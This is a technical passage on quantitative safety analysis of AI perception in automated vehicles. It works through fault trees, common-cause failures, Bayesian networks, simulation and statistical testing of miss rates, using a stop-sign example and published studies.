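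10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ of the driving time,

which is also the probability that a given sign falls within such a period. If nobody noticed until a yearly inspection, and the car drove 400 hours a year, the fault would last 200 hours on average. The probability per sign would be 2 × 10⁻⁴, about three times the network's own miss rate in the example below.

The probability of an AI error also depends on the mix of conditions, so the name of the basic event should include them. "AI component misses sign" is too vague. A better name is "AI component does not confirm a stop sign in time, over the expected mix of light and weather", because a reader can see from it which test would support the probability, and that the probability no longer applies if the fleet starts driving at night.

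The event in the fault tree should cover a vehicle's whole approach to a sign. An analyst could draw the individual images as basic events under a voting gate, which outputs a failure once enough of its inputs have failed. This would reproduce Pai's formula for 12 images, including its assumption that successive images are independent. The hazardous misperception patterns of Salay and colleagues fit a fault tree better because each already describes a complete sequence of errors.

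### The stop-sign tree

Suppose the car stops if either the camera or the map reports a stop sign. It then runs the sign only if both sources fail, so they meet at an AND gate. The AI component misses 6.4 signs in 100,000, the figure for independent image errors, and the map lacks one sign in 100. If these two events are independent, the car runs

6.4 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ of all signs,

which is about a third of the limit.

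Now suppose that a road authority puts up a stop sign at some roadworks, and a parked digger half hides it. The map lacks the sign because it is new, and the camera misses it because of the digger. If the car meets such a sign once in 100,000 signs, this common cause needs its own branch, which bypasses the AND gate:

| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability per sign |
|---|---|---|
| The camera misses the sign and the map happens to lack it | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
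| Roadworks half hide a new sign | 1 / 100,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The camera image is frozen and the map lacks the sign | 10⁻⁷ × 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | 1.06 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total is more than five times the limit. Testing the camera and the map separately would hardly reveal the problem, because the camera's miss rate has risen only from 6.4 to 7.4 in 100,000 and the map's has barely changed. But the map now lacks about one in seven of the signs that the camera misses, up from one in 100.

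General improvements do little against such a cause. Halving the ordinary miss rates of both the camera and the map would lower the total by less than 5%. The total would fall much further if the car recognised cones and barriers and approached every junction near them prepared to give way. If this worked in nine cases out of ten, the roadworks would contribute 10⁻⁶ and the total would be about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. This is within the limit but leaves little of it for failures of the planner and the brakes.

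The German car industry's association lists common cause analysis separately from fault tree analysis in its guide to methods (VDA, 2025). To find common causes, a team can list everything that the inputs to each AND gate share, such as the place, the weather, the training data, the power supply, the supplier and the update process. Some links are easy to overlook. For example, if the manufacturer built its map by running the stop-sign network over images from its fleet, the map would lack many of the same signs that the network misses.

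Redundancy can also increase false stops. A car that stops when either source reports a sign will stop falsely when either one reports a sign that isn't there, so false stops need an OR gate where missed signs have an AND gate. Voting among three sources is a common compromise.

### Three sensors and two votes

Werling and colleagues illustrate voting with a car that brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors, a camera, a lidar and a radar, detect the person. An error by one sensor alone can therefore neither prevent braking nor trigger it. Engineers record 1,000 representative encounters, in which the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. Since zero misses in 1,000 encounters does not prove that a sensor never fails, the miss probabilities are estimated slightly cautiously as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002.

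The car fails to brake if two or three sensors miss. With independent misses, the probability is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Each of the three products includes the case in which all the sensors miss, so the formula subtracts that case twice. Testing the complete car as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, which is about a hundred times as much data as analysing the sensors separately.

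The smaller test is enough only if the camera and lidar fail independently, which 1,000 encounters cannot confirm. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, a truck throws up so much spray that both sensors miss the pedestrian. The car would then fail about ten times as often as predicted. But the chance that 1,000 encounters include no such case is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, so the engineers would most likely record the same counts and make the same prediction. A black-box test with 100,000 encounters would include about ten such cases.

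One of the BMW examples contains a misprint. Werling and colleagues reuse the same counts for the partly blocked lane, where the car is allowed to fail to react at most once in two million encounters, but they print the three estimates ten times too small. The correct estimates make the vote fail about once in 91,000 encounters, which is 22 times too often, whereas the printed ones would make it fail about once in nine million and meet the limit.

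Werling and colleagues do not rely on independence in the full framework and give several reasons why it fails. Radar and lidar both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background. Long trucks can be hard to track, and a collision with a truck may also cause different injuries from one with a car. If ice causes the steering control to fail, the car is supposed to brake to a standstill, but the ice also lengthens the braking distance.

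They first counter common causes through design, using sensors that work on different physical principles and training each sensor's networks on separate data. They also measure performance within one hazard scenario at a time, so the figures for a stationary obstacle come only from encounters with stationary obstacles. Where engineers can name a remaining common cause, they split the data by it and estimate each part separately.

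Reliability engineers also have general models for dependent failures, such as the beta-factor model, in which a fixed share of each channel's failures affects all channels at once. Werling and colleagues note that this share is difficult to estimate when failures are rare. The share matters because if only 5% of the camera's misses in the stop-sign tree were shared with the map, they would add 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ and exceed the limit on their own.

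### A condition that affects several channels

A Bayesian network can represent a common cause directly. It is a diagram with a node for each uncertain quantity and an arrow from each node to those that depend on it. Every node has a table or formula that gives its probabilities for each combination of states of the nodes pointing to it. Multiplying the matching probability from each node gives the probability of any complete combination of states.

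Suppose the stop-sign car has no map but has a lidar that recognises the shape of a sign. Fog affects both sensors, so the network has arrows from the weather to the camera and to the lidar:

P(weather, camera, lidar) = P(weather) × P(camera | weather) × P(lidar | weather).

With illustrative figures:

| Weather | Share of signs | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, in this weather | Contribution to the total |
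|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5% | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Fog | 1% | 0.5% | 50% | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| All | 100% | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1% | | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

On average, the lidar misses one sign in 100, as the map did, so multiplying the averages would again give 6.4 × 10⁻⁷. The true figure is about 40 times as high and 12 times the limit. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% of signs in fog. If the manufacturer kept the car off the road in fog, the figure would fall to about 7 × 10⁻⁸.

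We can also use the network to infer causes from errors. If the camera has missed a sign, the probability of fog rises from 1% to 78%, and the probability that the lidar misses the same sign rises from 1% to 39%.

This calculation still assumes that the sensors fail independently within each kind of weather, which may not hold if the categories are too broad. Suppose all the camera's misses in fog happen in the densest tenth of the fog, where the lidar never detects anything. Each sensor's average miss rate in fog stays the same, but the contribution from fog doubles to 5 × 10⁻⁵. An analyst can add a node for fog density if there are enough data to fill in its table.

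*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) models an invented two-sensor perception system with both a fault tree and a Bayesian network. In the tree, the first sensor has trouble if an object is small or largely hidden, and it misses 1.4% of objects. The second has trouble only if traffic is dense and the object is far away, and it misses 0.84%. An AND gate multiplies these rates, giving a probability of 0.014 × 0.0084 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ that both sensors miss an object. But dense traffic also hides objects, so it affects the first sensor as well. The Bayesian network represents this dependence with an arrow, which a fault tree with independent basic events cannot include.

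The two models also rank the causes differently. One common measure divides the present failure probability by what it would be if a given cause never occurred. For dense traffic, the fault tree gives infinity, because in the tree the second sensor fails only in dense traffic. The network gives about 3.6, because it allows for misses outside the listed conditions. An engineer who trusted the tree would expect to eliminate the failures by keeping the car out of dense traffic.

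A Bayesian network with correct probabilities can still mislead someone who is choosing a remedy. In another example, Gansch and colleagues consider a camera that detects objects better in bright images. The images are bright largely because the weather is good, and the good weather improves detection. An engineer who overlooked this might brighten all images before detection. In their invented figures, this raises the share of missed objects from 5.5% to 5.66%, while shifting the images towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39%. Predicting the effect of a change requires a network whose arrows run from cause to effect, and a calculation that changes the brightness while leaving the weather as it is.

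### Simulating the encounter

Even a fault tree with every common cause in it has only two states for each event. Werling and colleagues consider this the main limitation of fault trees, which they recommend for first estimates early in a project. Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and brakes at 7 m/s², the value in the BMW example. It needs about 16 metres to stop. If it begins to brake 12 metres before an obstacle, it hits the obstacle at

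√(15² − 2 × 7 × 12) ≈ 7.5 m/s,

half its original speed. Like a pass-or-fail limit on detection distance, a tree would count this as a total failure.

The BMW framework therefore turns the Bayesian network into a simulation. For the partly blocked lane, the engineers first have to find out which circumstances affect the sensors. They list candidates, such as the angle of the obstructing vehicle, and test them on a track. In an example with artificial data, 100 runs that changed one factor at a time did not show that the angle mattered. A plan of 96 runs covering all combinations of four factors showed that it did, and that its effect depended on speed. Werling and colleagues advise keeping a factor with a weak effect if it acts on several sensors, because it can still raise the joint risk.

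They then model how the factors occur together. Fleet data show, for example, that two measures of the obstructing vehicle's position tend to rise together. A copula, a function that describes how quantities vary jointly, captures this link while each quantity keeps its own distribution. The simulation repeats the following steps many times:

1. Draw a random situation: the type and position of the obstructing vehicle and the speed of the automated car.
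2. Draw, for each sensor, the distance at which it detects the obstacle in that situation, or a complete miss.
3. Work out when each sensor would request braking, and take the middle one of the three distances, because the car brakes at the second request.
4. Calculate the speed of any collision and, from accident data, the probability of an injury.

The average over all repetitions is the probability of injury per encounter. Common causes need no special treatment at this stage, because all three sensors face the same situation in each repetition. In the BMW example, 100,000 repetitions give a probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, with a 95% confidence interval of ±1.1 × 10⁻⁵. At one encounter in 50 hours, this is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour, roughly seven times the rate for human drivers in the same example. The confidence interval covers only the randomness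 of the draws, so more repetitions would narrow it without correcting a wrong assumption about the sensors.

Sensitivity analysis then shows where the risk comes from. A local analysis changes one input slightly and measures how the result responds, which is useful for design choices such as where to set a threshold. A global analysis varies all uncertain inputs over their whole range. In the BMW example, it identifies the car's own speed as the dominant factor, and more accurate brake control would hardly help. At higher speeds, all three sensors detect the obstacle later and the car needs more room to stop.

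Werling and colleagues limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in neighbouring lanes, because the obstructing vehicles in the fleet data come from a congested lane alongside. They use a local analysis to choose the limit. They reject the more obvious remedies of shortening the delay before a sensor reports an obstacle, which would cause more false braking, and lowering the top speed, which would make the product much less useful. A fault tree with "obstacle detected too late" as a basic event would not have led them to limit the speed difference.

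The stop-sign tree is simple enough for an analyst to do the same by hand. If the camera misses one more ordinary sign in 100,000, the total rises by only 10⁻⁷, because the map catches 99% of such misses. An increase of one in 100,000 in half-hidden new signs adds 10⁻⁵, a hundred times as much, so the team should spend its next month on signs at roadworks.

### Joining failures and insufficiencies

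Simulation needs more data than many projects have, but a team can learn much from a fault tree without numbers. *Component Fault and Deficiency Tree (CFDT)* (Zeller, 2022) combines the analysis of failures with that of functional insufficiencies. The method extends component fault trees, in which each component has its own small tree, and these trees are connected as the components are. Failures enter through a component's inputs and leave through its outputs. The method adds a new kind of basic event, the deficiency, which is an insufficiency together with the triggering condition that activates it.

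For the stop-sign car, the camera's small tree would contain a cracked solder joint, and the AI component's tree would contain the deficiency "weak on dark shapes, and the sun is low behind the sign". Both lead to the output failure "sign not reported", which the planner's developers can connect to their own tree without knowing anything about neural networks.

In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Zeller applied the method at Siemens to a small rover that brakes for obstacles. The rover measures distances with ultrasonic sensors and detects pedestrians with a camera and a neural network. The hazards were a collision and an unintended stop. The minimal cut sets showed where protection was missing, and different experts could build parts of the tree separately. Zeller reports these results as evidence that the method is feasible, and notes that an insufficiency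 and its triggering condition sometimes need separate events.

That separation is particularly useful for common causes. If one expert includes low sun in a camera deficiency and another includes it in a driver monitor deficiency, the combined tree contains two apparently unrelated events. Using a separate "low sun" event in both places makes the link visible. Zeller had no way yet to assign probabilities to deficiencies and suggested Bayesian networks for this.

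*A safety analysis method for perceptual components in automated driving* (Salay, Angus and Czarnecki, 2019) adapts FMEA to misclassifications and traces their effects from the classifier to the control of the car, taking into account the classifier's uncertainty and possible attacks on it. The method was demonstrated on a network that labels every part of a street image. Such an analysis can supply the basic events for a fault tree. If the stop-sign network mistakes a stop sign for a give-way sign, the car may roll through the junction, while the reverse error makes it stop where nobody expects it to. These errors belong under different top events, so a single figure for "wrong class" would be of no use in either tree.

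### False precision and hidden assumptions

Khlaaf and Leveson object in general to assigning probabilities to software and new systems, and the examples above partly support their objection. The figure of 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the stop-sign car, which looks like a measurement, was wrong by a factor of 17 because of one kind of roadworks, and measuring the camera and the map more precisely could not have revealed the error. A manager who sees only the final figure may also take it as permission to stop looking for causes.

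A team that refuses to calculate still makes the assumption. A safety case that says the map provides redundancy for the camera relies on the map containing the signs that the camera misses, just as the multiplication does. In a fault tree, a reviewer can find the AND gate and ask for the evidence. Werling and colleagues report from experience, without a controlled comparison, that even approximate figures often lead to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative analysis.

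Gansch and colleagues sensibly suggest that experts draw the arrows of the network and that the probabilities come from data, because expert estimates of probabilities are prone to bias. Where the data do not justify an assumption, *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) recommends choosing the pessimistic one. For the stop-sign tree, the most pessimistic assumption is that the map lacks every sign that the camera misses. The car would then run 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ of all signs, 32 times the limit. This is surely too pessimistic, but comparing it with the 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ for independent failures shows that the choice of assumption alone changes the result by a factor of 100.

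On balance, the calculation is worth doing if the analyst publishes both figures and states the condition under which the car meets its limit. Since the camera misses 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ of signs and the car is allowed to run at most 2 × 10⁻⁶, the map may lack at most about 3% of the signs that the camera misses. Engineers can check this without assuming that camera and map errors are independent, by collecting missed signs from test drives and looking each one up on that day's map. If the map lacks five of the first 20, far more than 3%, the fault tree needs another branch.

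## Estimating error rates from tests

The fault tree for the stop-sign car assumed that the AI component misses 6.4 signs in 100,000. In a real project, the analyst has to estimate this rate from tests. Tests also show the conditions in which the component errs, which the team can then investigate. But establishing that an error rate is low takes a very large amount of testing, and each method of reducing that amount relies on an assumption that needs its own evidence.

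### A test without failures

Suppose the component misses each sign with probability p, independently of all other signs. It then recognises n signs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, the analyst sets this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

After n signs without a miss, the analyst can state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 3/n. This limit comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the miss rate p, using the fact that ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For a rate λ per hour and T hours of testing without an error, the equation is e^(−λT) = 0.05, and the limit is 3/T.

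| Claim | Testing needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| One failure in 10,000 hours, the figure Li Bo gave for autonomous driving | 30,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, the ISO 26262 limit for random hardware failures at ASIL D | 300 million hours |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ misses per sign, the limit for the stop-sign car | 1.5 million signs |

At five signs an hour, encountering 1.5 million signs takes 300,000 hours of driving. A hundred cars driving day and night would need about four months to drive that long, and more than 340 years to drive 300 million hours.

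The 95% describes the test, not the probability that the claim is true. A system whose miss rate is exactly at the limit would still get through 1.5 million signs without a miss one time in 20. A system has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. With a tenth of the permitted miss rate, it would pass about three times in four.

One miss raises the required number of signs from 1.5 million to about 2.4 million, and two misses raise it to 3.1 million. The team has to decide before the test how many misses it will accept. If the team starts again after every miss, a system with an error rate exactly at the limit has a better than even chance of completing a run without a miss within 14 attempts.

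Measuring a failure rate takes far more data than showing that it is below a limit. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 failures. At 2 × 10⁻⁶ failures per sign, the stop-sign car would have to pass about 48 million signs to produce that many.

### The infeasibility arguments

Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to road deaths. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Werling and colleagues use the term "approval trap" for trying to prove safety by building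 the car first and then measuring its failures on the road.

Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If software has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight, engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for one failure. Correcting faults during testing and extrapolating the improvement does not shorten the testing enough. For one experimental program, they predicted that it would take 340,000 years to find the last fault that had to be removed.

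Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should expect next. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a program has run 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without one is only 50%. For a 99% chance, it would need to have already run 99,000 hours without a failure.

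These arguments don't rule out testing the stop-sign car. Butler and Finelli count failure rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ per hour as moderate, and the car's limit of 10⁻⁵ missed signs per hour is in that range. Testing directly for the limit of 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour would take 30 million hours, a hundred times as long as testing for missed signs. The test for missed signs is shorter only because of the earlier estimate that one missed sign in a hundred injures somebody. If the true figure were one in ten, a car that passed the test could injure people ten times as often as the manufacturer's limit allows. The team would also have to repeat the test for every new version of the network.

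The simple formula is also useful for checking other people's claims. In a message titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list concedes that the formula's assumptions are normally wrong but recommends it for finding out how over-optimistic a claim is. If there is too little evidence for the claim even under ideal conditions, there is no need to discuss the details.

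### Why the bound is too hopeful for a trained model

The formula assumes independent trials, which successive images of the same sign are not. At ten images a second, a car collects 1.5 million images in 42 hours, but at five signs an hour it passes only about 210 signs, each of which appears in a group of similar images. Survey statisticians correct for such groups with the formula

effective number = N / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],

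where N is the number of images that show a sign, m the number per sign and ρ the correlation between images of the same sign. With 40 images per sign, the 210 signs appear in 8,400 images. At a correlation of 0.5, these are worth only about 410 independent ones.

Counting whole approaches to a sign solves that problem, but for any weakness that depends on the sign itself, the sample size is only the number of different signs. Suppose the test cars pass the same 300 signs 5,000 times each, making 1.5 million approaches. Suppose also that one sign in 1,000 has an unusual mounting or some other feature that makes the network miss it every time. The true miss rate is then at least 500 times the limit, but there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 signs is of this kind, in which case the cars complete the test without a miss.

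Test data can also differ from real road conditions because teams drive where it is convenient and archive the interesting scenes. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes that engineers draw test cases at random from a probability model of the conditions of use, and notes that existing test cases often follow a different distribution. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) points out that the usual estimate of the error rate, errors divided by samples, treats all inputs as equally probable.

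Wrong labels matter more as the target rate falls. If annotators overlook one sign in 10,000, a test with 1.5 million signs contains 150 unlabelled ones, while the limit allows only three misses on average. An engineer can correct a missing label if the network reports the sign, but nobody notices a sign that both the network and the annotator overlook. A second group could label a sample again, but 30,000 signs without a mistake would only show that the label error rate is below one in 10,000. A better check is to compare the labels with a source that does not depend on images, such as the road authority's register of signs.

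A test can understate a model's error rate if developers also used it to choose the model. Suppose they train 20 networks that all miss 1% of signs, make unrelated errors, and take the same test on 1,000 signs. Each network misses ten signs on average, but the luckiest will typically miss only about five. If the developers pick that one, they will report a miss rate of about 0.5%, half the true figure. They need a fresh test set for the final measurement, and they can use it only once, because if they change the network in response to the result and measure again, the set has become part of development.

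### A rare condition behind a good average

Night rain deserves separate attention. Vassilev and colleagues recently simulated approaches to a stop sign in rain, in darkness and with the sign partly hidden. In one case, the detector's confidence rose and then dropped. Its confidence was still negligible at 25.55 metres, the last point at which the car could stop. A developer who checked only whether the detector ever responded to the sign could have counted this approach as a success.

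Suppose the stop-sign team tests its component on 191,000 approaches and finds 12 misses, or 6.3 in 100,000. This is almost exactly the figure in the fault tree. The team did most of its driving in a dry region, and the cars will go on sale in a rainy one:

| Condition | Approaches in the test | Misses | Miss rate | Share of signs in use | Contribution to the rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
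| Day | 150,000 | 3 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 75% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Dry night | 40,000 | 4 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 20% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Rainy night | 1,000 | 5 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 5% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All | 191,000 | 12 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

To reweight the results, the analyst multiplies the miss rate in each condition by that condition's share in actual use and adds the products. For the delivery company's late shifts, the result is more than four times the raw average, and nearly 90% of it comes from rainy nights. The analyst needs evidence for the shares as well as the miss rates.

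Reweighting also shows where the data are thin. If the component had recognised all 1,000 signs on rainy nights, the upper limit for that condition would still be 0.3%. Multiplying this by the condition's weight of 5% gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, more than twice the raw average of the whole test. For a condition with no test data, the analyst has no basis for any limit below 100%. If such conditions make up one sign in 10,000, they could contribute as much as 10⁻⁴ to the overall error rate.

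The team should therefore base the number of further tests in each condition on the condition's miss rate as well as its share of use. By a standard result in survey statistics, the best number is roughly proportional to the share of use times the square root of the miss rate. With the figures above, about 40% of the new approaches should take place on rainy nights.

### Testing the channels separately

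If a car fails only when two channels fail together, engineers can test each channel against a much looser limit. They would need about 47,000 signs without a miss to show that the camera's miss rate is at most 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. Finding all of 300 signs on the map would show that the map lacks at most 1% of signs. The product of these two rates is well below 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the tests use a small fraction of the 1.5 million signs needed to test that limit directly. The three-sensor example of Werling and colleagues reduces the data needed in the same way.

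The saving depends on the camera's and the map's errors being independent, and confirming that assumption cancels the saving. For the car to meet its limit, the map may lack at most about 3% of the signs that the camera misses. To show this with 95% confidence, the team needs about 100 signs that the camera missed, all of them on the map. At a miss rate of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, collecting 100 misses takes about 1.6 million signs, roughly as many as the team would need without assuming independence.

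Butler and Finelli argued that testing can make redundant programs look independent when they are not. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in ten million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure. They might then assume the programs are independent and estimate the joint failure rate as 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the true rate is 1,000 times as high.

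Evidence suggests that such links are common. Butler and Finelli report an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams never influence each other, because some inputs are harder than others and one version's failure suggests that the input is hard. For example, a sign behind wet leaves is hard for every camera network, regardless of who trained it.

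Finding a link between camera and map errors can take much less data than ruling one out. On rainy nights, when the camera misses one sign in 200, the team needs only about 20,000 approaches to collect 100 misses. If the map lacks many of those signs, the result refutes the assumption that the errors are independent. If the map has them all, the result is evidence only about rainy nights, and the errors could still be linked at roadworks.

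### Using prior knowledge

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects to Kalra and Paddock's calculation because people always know something about a car before they test it. It asks instead how much the test driving adds to the confidence they already had. Bayesian statistics answers this question by having the assessor express the earlier belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and update it with the test results.

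Littlewood and Strigini use a family of priors with two parameters, a and b. After t₀ trials without a failure, the probability of t more is

[(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ.

With a = 1, the prior has the same effect as b earlier trials without a failure. If the stop-sign team can justify b = 1 million signs, it needs to test another 500,000 without a miss to reach the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶. If the component misses one sign during the test, the team needs to test about 1.4 million signs instead of 500,000.

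It is hard to justify assuming such a low error rate before testing. Results from an earlier version of the network are relevant only to the extent that the new version behaves similarly, and a record of careful development is weak evidence for rates this low. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants an expected lifetime of about a million hours but is willing to test for only 1,000. That person essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test. The calculation is then correct, but the test contributes almost nothing to the result.

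One answer is to ask the assessor for only a few modest statements and assume the least favourable prior consistent with them. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies this conservative approach to a car that moves from one operating area to another. The assessor states, for instance, that they are 90% confident the failure probability in each area is below some small value, and combines this with the scenarios the car has completed without failure in both areas. For the stop-sign car, experience in one city could then count towards approval in the next, though with less weight.

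A conservative method can make confidence very hard to regain after an error. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) compares four theorems that represent different conservative assessors. As long as the software makes no errors, all four require the same number of correct classifications for 95% confidence. After a single error, the required numbers differ, and under one theorem no finite number of further correct classifications restores the lost confidence. An assessor should therefore work out the consequences of one error before agreeing to a prior, because a trained network can be expected to make errors.

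### Simulation aimed at rare events

A simulator can produce more approaches than a fleet, but plain random simulation has the same problem as driving. To see one event of probability p, engineers need about 1/p runs on average. Importance sampling gets round this by making the dangerous conditions more frequent in the simulator than on the road and correcting for it afterwards. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives the standard estimate:

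P(miss) ≈ (1/N) × Σ [p(x) / q(x)], summed over the runs that end in a miss.

Here N is the number of runs, p(x) the probability of situation x on the road and q(x) its probability in the simulator.

Suppose half-hidden signs make up one sign in 1,000 on the road, and engineers raise this to one in two in their tests. In 10,000 runs, the component misses 50 of the 5,000 half-hidden signs. Each miss has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated rate of such misses on the road is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁵. Without importance sampling, the engineers would need 100,000 runs on average to see one such miss.

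The gain applies only to conditions that the engineers chose to make frequent. In the same simulation, each ordinary sign has a weight of about 2, so missing one would have added 2 × 10⁻⁴ to the estimate and made it 21 times as high.

Subset simulation, which *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) develops further, divides a rare event into a series of more frequent ones. Suppose the component confirms one sign in ten only within 70 metres of the line, one in ten of those only within 60 metres, and so on down to 30 metres. The probability that it confirms a sign only within 30 metres is then 10⁻⁵. With 1,000 runs for each of the five steps, the estimate takes 5,000 runs, whereas direct simulation would take about ten million to produce 100 such cases.

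This works if failures develop out of near-failures. Suppose the network never recognises a regional sign design that the car meets once in 100,000 approaches. The first 1,000 runs will almost certainly not include it, and the later steps only explore variations on the late detections already found.

Searching for failures is a different task from estimating how often they happen. A list of 500 simulated crashes may be very useful to developers, but it doesn't give the crash rate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that methods for finding individual failures usually cover only a limited part of all the ways to fail.

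Engineers have begun to use these search methods on commercial products. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested an automated truck in a scenario where another vehicle cuts into its lane on a highway, while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Two learning-based methods found rare failures where plain random simulation had found none. Earlier demonstrations had used simple academic driving programs, so this is good evidence that the search works on a real system. However, only sensor measurements can show how often such noise occurs on the highway.

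Burton and Herd observe that synthetic camera images reduce labelling mistakes, because the simulator records where it placed the sign, but that they may not match real surroundings in detail or in how often things appear. The stop-sign team can check this by reproducing some of its real rainy-night approaches in the simulator. If the network misses the sign on the road but finds it in the simulated version, the simulator lacks whatever caused the miss.

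### Reliability models built on the input distribution

The reweighting above used three broad conditions. Zhao and colleagues took the idea much further in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021), and Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended it. Their model estimates the probability that a classifier gets the next random input wrong, in four steps:

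1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer.
2. Estimate from operational data how often an input falls into each cell.
3. Generate random inputs within each cell and count how often the classifier gets them wrong.
4. Multiply the two figures for each cell, add up the products, and calculate an upper limit from the combined uncertainty.

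The overall error rate is λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ, where Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i and λᵢ is the error rate in that cell. This is Pai's sum over all inputs, computed cell by cell. The 95% upper limit on λ is the estimate plus 1.645 times its standard deviation.

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the steps on points in a square with sides of length 1. The two closest points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so they choose cells with sides of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. An image has far too many pixels to divide into cells this way, so they compress images into a few features with a second network, estimate the distribution of those features, and turn selected points back into images.

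The model's advantage is that each test image also provides evidence about similar images, because random variations around it show whether the network's answer is stable. But the model needs six assumptions, which Dong and colleagues state openly, and two of them are hard to accept for the stop-sign network.

In cells that contain no labelled data, the model determines the correct answer by a vote among the classifier's own predictions, assuming that the classifier does better than chance in every cell. If the stop-sign network consistently predicts "no sign" in a region of unlabelled low-sun images that do contain stop signs, the vote makes "no sign" the correct answer, and the model records an error rate of zero even though the network is always wrong there.

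The other assumption is that the errors in the estimates are independent. Suppose 10,000 cells have equally uncertain contributions. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the uncertainty of the sum is only 100 times that of one cell. If the errors share a cause, such as an operational dataset with too few winter images, they don't cancel, and the uncertainty is 10,000 times that of one cell. An upper limit calculated by assuming independence would then be much too low.

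*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) also extends each test result to nearby cases, but for whole driving scenarios. The method assumes that a car that passes a test case will very probably pass similar ones, and uses this assumption to calculate the minimum number of tests. The assumption is plausible for the mechanics of driving, since a car that stops comfortably from 48 km/h will also stop from 47.

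Littlewood and Strigini reject extending test results to similar inputs for software in general, because a tiny change in the input can change the output completely. Neural networks are known for the same weakness, so Dong and colleagues include robustness in their model. Extending a result is therefore reasonable where somebody has tested similar inputs. For the stop-sign network, a team could shift, darken and blur each test image slightly and check whether the output stays the same. If the network recognises a sign but misses it when the image is 2% darker, the team should not assume that it handles similar images correctly.

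### How uncertain the estimate itself is

A confidence interval covers only the luck of the draw. Burton and Herd call the difference between the estimated failure rate and the rate in actual use the "assurance gap", and sort the reasons for it with a scheme by the economist Sheila Dow. Applied to the rainy-night result of 5 misses in 1,000, the scheme looks like this:

| Level | Source of uncertainty | Rainy-night example | What the team can do |
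|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the world | Nobody knows whether it will rain at the next sign | State a probability |
| 2 | Limited sample | The true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.16% to 1.2% | Test more signs on rainy nights |
| 3 | Incomplete or unsuitable evidence | All 1,000 signs stood in one well-lit city | Test on unlit roads and in other places |
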